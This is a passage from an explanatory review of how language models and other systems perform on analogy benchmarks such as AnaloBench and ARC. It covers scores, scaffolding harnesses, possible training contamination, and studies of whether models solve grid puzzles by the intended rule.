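| People, one attempt | 69.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.1% | 29.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.6% | 7.2% |

The models got 12 attempts at each puzzle, spread over different prompts and formats, and got credit if any attempt was correct. The 80 undergraduates had one attempt. Even with this advantage, GPT-5.2 scored about 10 points below the undergraduates on exact answers.

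It is harder to say how much of that gap is about analogy. In puzzles based on pulleys, Gemini identified the right idea every time and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never identified it and solved none. That suggests finding the source helps, although a model that has worked out the rule may also find it easier to name the source. Among people, naming a valid analogy correlated only moderately with getting the grid right (0.39). Some puzzles can be solved without the analogy. For example, one draws on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, but a solver can get it by noticing that the purple area stays the same size.

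Claude Opus 4.5's score is suspiciously low. Chen and colleagues left each model at its default reasoning setting and asked for the finished grid, so the score may reflect that setting more than the model's ability. One of the researchers graded every answer by hand, which matters most for the column that counts answers with small mistakes as correct.

### Long stories and larger models

*AnaloBench* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models are better at finding analogies between long stories. It started with 340 short sentences grouped by shared meaning, such as "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". GPT-4 expanded each into stories of about 10 and 30 sentences. A solver read one story and picked the closest analogy from four options.

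| Solver | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| Tulu 2 (70 billion parameters) | 71.8% | 51.2% | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3% | 46.4% | 30.8% |
| Claude 2 | 68.2% | 30.2% | 25.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Within four families of open models, larger versions did better on single sentences but hardly better on longer stories. Ye and colleagues concluded that scale would not solve the problem. They also gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 a bank of 200 stories and asked for the ten best matches. Both did little better than picking at random, except for GPT-4 Turbo on single sentences.

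The evidence that people handle long stories better than models do is weak. Three people, who agreed on their answers after discussion, answered only 30 questions at the 30-sentence length. They got 22 right, for a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 86%, which includes GPT-4's 60.7%. GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model on the longest stories, so the plateau among open models in 2024 didn't show that progress had stopped.

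Later results suggest that scale does help, at least with short stories. Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, reran the 18 classic story problems that Webb and colleagues had used. They asked each question 100 times and balanced the answer order, which had misled GPT-4 in Lewis and Mitchell's test. Llama 3.1 scored 65% with 8 billion parameters and 85% with 70 billion, while GPT-4o scored 82% and its smaller version 70%. People scored 85%. But the larger models did not do badly on the same stories as people, so equal averages don't show that they solve the problems in the same way. Newer models may also have seen the stories before, since they have been in print since 1993 and Webb and colleagues put them online.

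A harder test comes closer to having models find an analogy themselves. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, each model rated how well 20 short stories matched a given one, and the true matches were stories that illustrated the same proverb. Mean average precision, which is 1 when every true match ranks above every false one, was about 0.82 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and about 0.35 for Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Given one true match and one false one, the two newer models ranked the true one higher 89% of the time, while the Llama models did so about half the time, the level expected by chance.

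That is a large improvement on the near-random searches of 2024, but the task was easier because it had 20 candidates instead of 200 and the stories were short. Neither of these later studies used 30-sentence stories, so they don't show whether story length still hurts newer models' performance.

Proverbs also show how much these scores depend on knowing the material. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tested 14 open models on matching a new situation to one of four proverbs. In one Japanese item, a maths teacher checks exam papers twice for errors, and the answer is a proverb about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Accuracy was 12 to 52 points lower in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese than on an existing English test.

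The English test dates from 2022 and used different questions, so part of the gap may come from easier or more familiar items. The models were also fairly small (up to 35 billion parameters), and the prompt did not ask them to reason in steps. Still, a solver can't apply a proverb it doesn't understand, however good it is at analogy. In the shuffled alphabet problems, by contrast, the prompt contains everything the solver needs to know.

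### Do the gains on short puzzles carry over?

Newer models do better on some of these problems. Claude 3 matched students on problems that GPT-3 mostly or often failed, and the models of late 2025 are far better at identifying analogous stories than the small open models tested alongside them. These gains make it implausible that models improved at letter puzzles only by learning those puzzles.

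But a model's score on one kind of analogy is a poor guide to its score on another. GPT-4 did much worse than people on shuffled alphabets but about as well as students on Musker and colleagues' standard problems. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked stories equally well, yet GPT-5.2 solved six times as many of Chen and colleagues' puzzles. Differences in settings and in skill at drawing grids may explain much of that gap. None of these studies also gave its models the letter puzzles, so they don't show how much of a gain on one task carries over to the other.

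The gains look most secure when the prompt supplies a relation or a short list of candidates, and weakest when the model has to judge whether an analogy applies at all. Claude 3 couldn't ignore words unrelated to the pattern, and the 2025 models used ill-fitting stories after a hint that a story might help. Sen and colleagues always included one story that fitted. Adding problems that neither story fits would show whether newer reasoning models can reject a bad analogy when there is no good one.

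## Scores on the ARC grid puzzles and how they were reached

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to need very little knowledge and to make the solver find a new rule every time. Story analogies, by contrast, draw on knowledge of people, animals or business, so a low score on them can come from missing knowledge rather than weak reasoning. Scores have risen further on ARC than on any other analogy problems. On the private test set of its second version, the best competition entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

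Few of the top scores come from a model alone. Some systems have the model write and run programs, some retrain it on each puzzle, and some let it reason at great length. The method behind the rise in scores affects what the rise shows about analogical reasoning.

### What Chollet wanted to measure

In 2019 Chollet defined general intelligence as a system's ability to acquire new skills efficiently and solve problems it was not designed or trained to solve. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), nobody should be able to prepare for an ARC puzzle. The puzzles draw on basic notions that children usually have before they turn four, which Chollet calls "core knowledge". The public training puzzles are meant to use all of these notions, so a solver can learn them there.

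A letter puzzle gives one source case, while an ARC puzzle typically gives three. The extra cases matter because they let a solver check a guess. Here is a made-up puzzle with two example pairs, where slashes separate the rows of a grid and 0 is an empty cell:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 |
| Pair 2 | 3 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 0 5 |
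| Test | 4 0 0 / 7 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

The first pair fits both "turn the grid upside down" and "coloured cells fall to the bottom". The second pair rules out turning the grid upside down, because that would put the 5 at the top. In the test grid the 7 falls to the bottom and the 4 lands on it, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 / 7 0 0.

Version 2 of the test, released in early 2025, keeps this format but uses more complex puzzles. Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover by acting, so it tests exploration and planning as well as analogy.

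People find the first two versions manageable. Two people who tried version 1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The often-quoted human score of 100% on version 2 is a panel's score. A puzzle counted as solved if two people solved it, out of as many as ten who tried, so the 100% could include a puzzle that eight people failed.

A score also means little without the name of the test set. Besides the public and semi-private puzzles, ARC has a fully private set used only to test competition entries. Those entries run offline on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Kaggle's "public leaderboard" uses the semi-private puzzles and is called public because everyone can see the scores.

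### The rise in scores

Scores on version 1 rose slowly at first and then quickly. In a statement that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet said that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, though he didn't name the test set. The best competition entry reached 55.5% in 2024, up from 33%, according to ARC Prize (2024). In December 2024, o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 75.7%. A second run with 172 times as much computing scored 87.5%.

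| Date | Version and test set | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1, private | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | 1, semi-private | o3-preview | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | 1, semi-private | o3-preview, 172 times the computing | 87.5% |
| July 2026 | 1, semi-private | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% |
| November 2025 | 2, private | Best competition entry | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | 2, semi-private | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
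| December 2025 | 2, semi-private | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% |
| July 2026 | 2, semi-private | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% |
| December 2026 | 2, private | Best competition entry | 91.25% |

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on version 1's public training puzzles, so its result was not strictly zero-shot. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for that purpose, so this broke no rule, but no one has reported such training for GPT-3 or GPT-4o. The semi-private set was also small. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its size as 100 puzzles, so the 75.7% score has a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 83%. Neither the training nor the small sample comes close to explaining the jump from 5%.

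Unanswered puzzles can greatly distort a score. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort, the model answered only 29 of the 100 semi-private puzzles in version 1 of the benchmark and got 89% of those right. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* warns that this figure is unrepresentative because harder puzzles were more likely to go unanswered. The score would be about 26% under the leaderboard's rule, which counts missing answers as wrong.

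By mid-2026 a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, could match o3-preview. Its weights are free to download, and it scored 89.0% on version 1 at two cents a puzzle. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives its cost on version 2 as four cents. Larger commercial models had already scored higher on version 2. The company blog IntuitionLabs reports 69% to 75% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, without naming the test set.

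The 2026 competition results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on version 2's private puzzles, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The article wrongly says ARC Prize received 90 papers in 2024 (it was 2025), but EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. With 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for that score is about 85% to 95%. The foundation is now working on a fourth version, for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

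Scores from competition entries and commercial models aren't directly comparable. Competition entries have to run on modest hardware without internet access, which makes the 91.25% score more impressive, but each team also built its system for this one kind of puzzle.

### Writing a program and testing it

Many of the best systems don't ask the model for the output grid. They ask it for a computer program that turns each input into its output, and they run the program on the test input. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses* gives the procedure in detail for version 1 (*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) is its full title):

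1. Some copies of the model explore the example pairs, and the system condenses what they found into summaries.
2. Another copy reads the pairs and the summaries. It describes the rule in words, gives its reasoning and writes the rule as a Python function.
3. The software runs the function on every example input and counts how many outputs match exactly. The model can debug a function that crashes or runs too long, but the function scores zero if it still fails.
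4. The system ranks the functions by that count, merges those that predict the same test grid, and submits the top few grids.

In the falling-cells puzzle, a function that turns the grid upside down matches one pair out of two, so the system ranks it low. A function that copies every coloured cell to the bottom row of its column matches both pairs, but in the test grid it writes the 7 over the 4 and gets the answer wrong. The correct function also matches both pairs, so the number of matches can't distinguish the two. The merging in step 4 helps because it keeps the system from using both permitted attempts on the same grid.

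With this method, the model has to find the relation, but the computer applies it. GPT-4 did something similar when it wrote code for the shuffled alphabet. The method doesn't show whether a rule that fits the examples is the one the designer intended. Researchers have studied that question using ConceptARC, a simpler set of grid puzzles.

Some ARC puzzles can be solved without a language model. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge. AlexNot scored 16 out of 120 (13.33%) on version 2's public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the winning system of 2025, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

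So a solver can complete some of these puzzles by searching through ideas that people gave it. This approach scores far below 91.25%, but it is a reason not to treat every point on ARC as evidence of human-like abstraction.

### Refinement loops

In a refinement loop, the system drafts a solution, checks it and uses the result to draft a better one, repeating until the solution reproduces every example pair. Chollet and colleagues call refinement loops the defining theme of 2025. Two of the entries they describe differ mainly in the language of the solution. Jeremy Berman's system evolves rules written in English, while Eric Pang's evolves Python programs and builds a library of reusable pieces.

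The company Poetiq provides the clearest measurement of what a loop adds. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes its system, in which the model writes code for a puzzle, and software runs the code, checks it, fixes errors and combines several independent runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% on version 2 at $0.81 a puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) verified that it scored 54% with Poetiq's loop, at $31 a puzzle. The model was the same, so the loop and its extra computing account for all 23 points. Poetiq reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a puzzle.

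Refinement loops need a way to tell a good draft from a bad one, and ARC puzzles include example pairs with known outputs that software can use to test each draft. Word analogies have no equivalent test, so someone who answers "diary is to person as biography is to" with "author" can't run the answer to see whether it fails. Chollet and colleagues argue more broadly that current systems can reliably automate a task if the model has enough knowledge of the area and the task gives a signal that software can check. Gains from refinement loops on ARC are therefore weak evidence about story analogies, where neither the model nor its software can check a match.

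### Training at test time

Normally a model's weights (its parameters) stay fixed while it answers. In test-time training, the system adjusts them for each puzzle. It briefly trains the model on the puzzle's example pairs, usually adding extra versions made by rotating the grids or swapping colours, before asking for the test output. The winning systems in the 2024 and 2025 competitions both used this method. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, started from a model with 4 billion parameters and also trained it on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

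Other researchers have dropped the prior training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network learned from the example pairs of the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle also had its own learned code, which indicated the rule to apply while letting the network share what it learned across puzzles. The network scored 44% on version 1's public evaluation set and 7% on version 2.

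CompressARC trains a network of only 76,000 parameters on a single puzzle at a time, looking for the shortest description that reproduces the examples. The idea is that a short description is more likely to capture the real rule than a long one that lists the cells. The method scored 20% on version 1's evaluation set.

These tiny networks were never trained on text, so they can't be reproducing patterns from the internet. But they also did poorly on version 2, where CompressARC scored 4% and the Tiny Recursive Model, a 7-million-parameter network that revises its answer up to 16 times, scored 8%. Their success on version 1 mostly shows that quite simple methods can solve some of its puzzles.

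### Long reasoning

Commercial reasoning models can do something like a refinement loop inside a single answer. Their written reasoning contains guesses, checks and corrections. In one passage that ARC Prize published, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution breaks a condition of the puzzle and that it will look again at how the boxes are arranged.

More reasoning generally raises scores, but how much depends on the puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 84% at low effort to 89% at maximum effort on version 1's semi-private puzzles, and from 46% to 61.4% on version 2's. On version 2's public set, though, it solved some puzzles at high effort that it missed at maximum effort. Models also reason more than they need to. Gemini 3 Pro solved one version 1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a variant that reasons longer, used 138,000.

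The top systems of 2026 combine several of these methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the Kaggle public leaderboard for version 2. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder pruned and compressed to fit on four modest graphics cards. Several copies of the model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the output grids. If the twelve-hour run covered all 240 hidden puzzles, each puzzle got about 12 minutes on one card.

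Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the rise from 24% to 91.25%. The starting models clearly matter, though. Frieder's starting model has 44 times as many parameters as the one that won in 2025, and it can write and debug code on its own.

### The same model, 37 points apart

Version 3 tests much more than analogy, but it gives the best evidence of how much a harness can change a score. At each step the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, with no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs on each level with a baseline set by people who were also new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

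| Date | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The scores up to September are for the semi-private games. Faisal's report of the December scores doesn't name the set.)

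With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%. The extra effort added 24 points with the standard harness but almost nothing when the model's reasoning was kept between moves.

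OpenAI had already given an explanation in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

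OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning, and the other replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% by the same measure.

OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra point the same way, and the explanation is plausible. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so the higher score is the better guide to what a model can do. ARC Prize uses the plain harness to treat every company's model alike and to make weaknesses easier to see. But the plain harness isn't neutral, since it lowers some models' scores more than others'. Gemini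 4 Argon lost 48 points under it and GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30, so a ranking on the plain harness partly measures how well each model performs without its earlier reasoning.

Other harnesses supply more of the strategy for solving the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with more effort and kept the better result. GPT-6 Astra later did something similar without being told to, describing the games in its own compact shorthand.

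### Have the models seen these puzzles before?

ARC Prize worries that models may have trained on ARC material even if the answers haven't leaked. Its prompts for language models give the puzzles as digits and mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet when Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one puzzle, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses to display those digits. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material.

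Chollet and colleagues also say that models are now overfitting to ARC versions 1 and 2, by accident or on purpose. Ordinarily, an overfitted model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a hidden test set exposes the problem. But the public and hidden ARC puzzles are so alike that a reasoning model trained on the public ones also gets better at the hidden ones. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much this helps.

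The colour names show that Gemini recognised the format, but knowing that 3 is green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. A tester can measure how much a model relies on the format by replacing the digits with other symbols, which removes the familiar code but keeps the rules the same. A lower score may not mean that the model relied on the format, because unfamiliar symbols can also make a grid harder to read. Replacing digits with symbols barely hurt GPT-4's performance on Lewis and Mitchell's matrices, but GPT-4 was a much older model and the task was much simpler.

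Private test sets limit the problem of leaked answers. Competition entries run offline, so the 120 private puzzles never reach a company's servers, and Chen's score of 91.25% can't come from memorised solutions unless someone broke the rules. ARC Prize (2026) also argues that nobody can memorise the games in version 3, because the test uses a hidden set.

Keeping the test puzzles private does much less to stop models from training on similar ones. Version 2's public training puzzles come from version 1, which has been online since 2019, so almost any model a team downloaded in 2026 could have trained on them. Teams also train on artificial puzzles in the same style, as the 2025 winners did, and the rules allow it. Vakde says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles. If that is right, a high score on the private set shows that a system can recombine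 familiar ideas into rules it hasn't seen, which is still much more than GPT-4o could do in 2024.

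## Whether models solve grid puzzles by the intended rule

A solver can produce a correct grid using the wrong rule. In the falling-cells puzzle, ARC scoring would pass the program that ignored stacking on any test grid with at most one coloured cell per column. Researchers have looked for such cases by asking solvers to state their rules and by testing one rule on many grids, mostly with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format.

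### ConceptARC and GPT-4's early scores

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) argued in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that ARC falls short as a test of concepts because many of its puzzles are hard even for people and it doesn't test the same idea repeatedly. A solver that gets one counting puzzle right may have used a trick unrelated to counting.

ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "center", "count" and "clean up", with ten easy, handwritten puzzles for each. Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 in all, and later studies usually treat each grid as a separate task. Puzzles about the same concept differ a lot. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape. In another, the solver keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they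 match and only the left half if they don't.

Moskvichev and colleagues knew that a few of their puzzles allow shortcuts, such as copying the test grid exactly. They relied on variety within each group of puzzles, since a shortcut that works on one puzzle is unlikely to work on most of the group.

People did much better than GPT-4 on the puzzles. The 415 people in the study had three guesses at each test grid and got 91% right. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) report that GPT-4 scored 19% overall in the same study with the randomness in its output turned off and 25% with some randomness. They thought the original prompt might have explained too little, so they added instructions and a solved example. GPT-4 then got 33%, also with three guesses. The winning program from a 2020 ARC competition, which searches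 through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, got 52%.

GPT-4 also failed many of the simplest puzzles, which Moskvichev and colleagues had written only to check that participants were paying attention. People solved 95% of these and GPT-4 solved at most 69%. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images solved about 25% when given the puzzles as pictures instead of digits.

### Right grids from other rules

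By 2025 the scores had changed greatly. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the 480 test grids to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt per grid and had to return an output grid and a rule in plain words.

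With the grids written as digits, o3 got 77.1% right at medium effort, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude often wrote the correct grid in the wrong format, and accepting those answers would raise its score to 72.5%. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, got 14.6% with nearly the same prompt. People got 73%. This is lower than 91% because it counts only people's first guesses in the 2023 study. They knew they had two more guesses, so some may have been careless with the first.

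Beger and colleagues then sorted the stated rules into three kinds. An *intended* rule uses the idea the designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the example pairs but relies on a different idea. An *incorrect* rule fails on at least one example pair. They did this for all three models in a setting where the models could also run Python code, which lowered o3's score slightly to 75.6%.

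o3 and Gemini each gave an unintended or incorrect rule with about 27% of their correct grids. The share was about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

One puzzle shows how an unintended rule can succeed. The input is a row of coloured cells, and the output is the single colour in the middle. A human participant gave exactly that rule, and so did o3. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them from low to high and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. These made-up rows show when the two rules agree:

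| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 4 1 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 6 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 3 6 | 3 | 6 |

In the first row, 4 is the only value that appears just once, so both rules pick it. In the second and third rows every value appears once, and the second smallest happens to be in the middle. The last row has the same kind of cells in a different order, and Claude's rule fails. The digits are only codes for colours, so "second smallest" would mean nothing to a person looking at a red, a grey and a light blue square. On the real puzzle, Claude's rule fitted the examples, Gemini's rule was almost the same, and both gave the right output.

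Other unintended rules don't use the digits as numbers. In one puzzle, the solver must find the shape at the bottom of a pile. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one underneath, but it would fail if a thin cross lay on top of a solid square.

Unintended rules were most common in the concept group about piles like this one, where they made up 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples. They made up 52% in the "clean up" group, where the solver removes stray cells from a pattern. o3 did worst on that group, getting 47% of the grids right with Python available, compared with 89% for people. It did better than people on counting, by 80% to 61%.

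### Do unintended rules matter?

An unintended rule could be harmless. Chen and colleagues describe a clock puzzle that fits both "rotate the pointer on the right dial by 90°" and "rotate the hour hand by 90°". People prefer the second, but both rules give the same grids.

In Beger and colleagues' study, unintended rules often led to wrong answers. With digits and Python, o3 got 264 of 275 test grids right (96%) when it stated an intended rule, but 76 of 137 (55%) when it stated an unintended one. These counts are calculated from the study's percentages. An unintended rule fits the examples by definition, so the difference appeared only on the test grids. Part of it may come from difficulty, since o3 probably resorted to odd rules on harder puzzles. But a rule that works on about half of new grids is clearly worse than the intended one.

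The same arithmetic changes the ranking of the models:

| Solver | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 58% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| People | | | 73.0% | At least 54% |

When the grids were given as digits, o3 scored about 21 points higher than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule almost equally often (275 and 276 times). Part of the gap arose because Claude often found the intended rule but then produced a wrong or badly formatted grid. The rest came from grids that o3 got right using some other rule. On this evidence, o3 was not much better than Claude at finding the abstraction, despite its higher score.

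With images, accuracy instead understates how often the models find the intended rule. All three models stated the rule more often than they solved the puzzle, and o3 stated it for 40.0% of the puzzles but solved 29.2%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place, and Beger and colleagues found such an error in about half of o3's image answers. But o3 stated the intended rule less often with images than with digits, so poor vision also made the rules harder to find.

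### How fair is the comparison with people?

People saw coloured pictures, while the highest-scoring models read digits. A person given a table of digits might also notice that the answer was always the second smallest number. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores on these same digits as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that their own results count against that inference. This is a fair answer to those claims, but 27% and 7% are still not directly comparable.

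The image results suggest that presenting the puzzles as digits leads to some of the unintended rules. When o3 saw pictures and could not run Python, 4 of its 59 correct answers (7%, over two effort settings) came with an unintended rule, compared with about 20% when it saw digits and could not run Python. With pictures and Python, the rate was 19%, possibly because o3 used code to turn the pictures into numbers. But 59 answers is a small sample, and the puzzles that o3 could solve by sight were probably the easiest.

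A second problem is that Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, because the rules were missing, unclear or irrelevant. The 7% figure counts none of these as unintended or incorrect. If they resembled the rest, the human figure would be about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be about 26%, just below o3's 27%. That worst case is very unlikely, since a person who writes a lazy description can still have the intended rule in mind. So people probably use the intended rule more often than o3, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

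The 2023 study also didn't collect rules from people whose grids were wrong, so the table shows only that people found the intended rule for at least 54% of the grids.

A model may also not have used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the model's output grid, and for grids written as digits it did in 92% to 98% of answers, depending on the model. That makes the stated rules more believable, but when the grid is correct, a match doesn't show which rule the model used, because the intended and unintended rules often give the same grid. A model could follow the intended rule, such as finding the middle cell, and describe it badly, or follow an unintended rule and state the intended one.

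Sorting the rules also takes judgment. Four members of the team sorted 192 rules independently, and pairs of them agreed on 85% of the rules on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. This agreement is high enough to trust a gap of 20 points, but probably not a gap of three or four.

The models also varied between attempts. On 48 test grids that each model tried three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, though the overall rates stayed stable. The 27% therefore describes how o3 tends to behave and doesn't identify particular puzzles that it always solves in an odd way.

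### What is known about newer models

Beger and colleagues didn't repeat the rule analysis on models newer than o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best. They did run a small test on GPT-5.2 with the public ARC puzzles. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and ran each version twice.

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
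|---|---|---|
| ARC version 1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC version 2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues take the drop as a sign that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the digit code through training on ARC material. That's plausible, though the symbols may just be harder to read. Either way, GPT-5.2 solved about two-thirds of the version 1 puzzles in a code that ARC doesn't use, so most of its score did not depend on the digits.

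A second study goes further with newer models. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, started from the idea that someone who has really learned a rule can use it in several ways. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, mostly at low effort. Besides the usual output grid, each model had five jobs for every puzzle:

- Write a Python program that carries out the rule.
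- Judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it.
- Invent a new pair that follows it.
- Repair a faulty pair.
- Work back from an output grid to an input that could have produced it.

For the middle-colour puzzle, the last job would be to take a grey cell and write any row with grey in the middle.

On the 400 public training puzzles of ARC version 1, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude got 84% to 89% of the output grids right. The five models did all five other tasks correctly on 21% to 58% of puzzles. The models also ranked differently on these tasks than on output grids. Gemini and Claude were almost level on output grids, but Gemini did all five tasks correctly on 58% of puzzles and Claude on 38%. Kimi was the worst of the five models on output grids, but it matched Claude on the five tasks and did nearly twice as well as MiniMax.

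Part of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that does each job correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would do all five correctly only 44% of the time. The models scored 7 to 19 points higher than this calculation predicts from their own scores. In a small test on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed, doing the five different jobs once each exposed a failure only slightly more often (25.5% of the time) than repeating one job five times (20.2%).

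Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five jobs only 1% to 8% of the time. Those scores are very low, but there is no human score to compare them with because no outside group did the five jobs. Before a puzzle went into the set, a team member who hadn't written it had to solve it, but only by producing the output grid. Careful people might also fail to write a program that handles every variation of a rule.

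The models' trouble with judging pairs is stronger evidence about whether they use the intended rule. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% (GPT-5.4) and 71% of the wrong outputs that people had made, which often came from applying a similar but incorrect rule. A solver that understood the rule well should reject most of those outputs.

Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict their own correct programs. When a model's program was right but its answer on another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. But the result does show that models often fail to use a rule correctly in one task after writing it down correctly in another.

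### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

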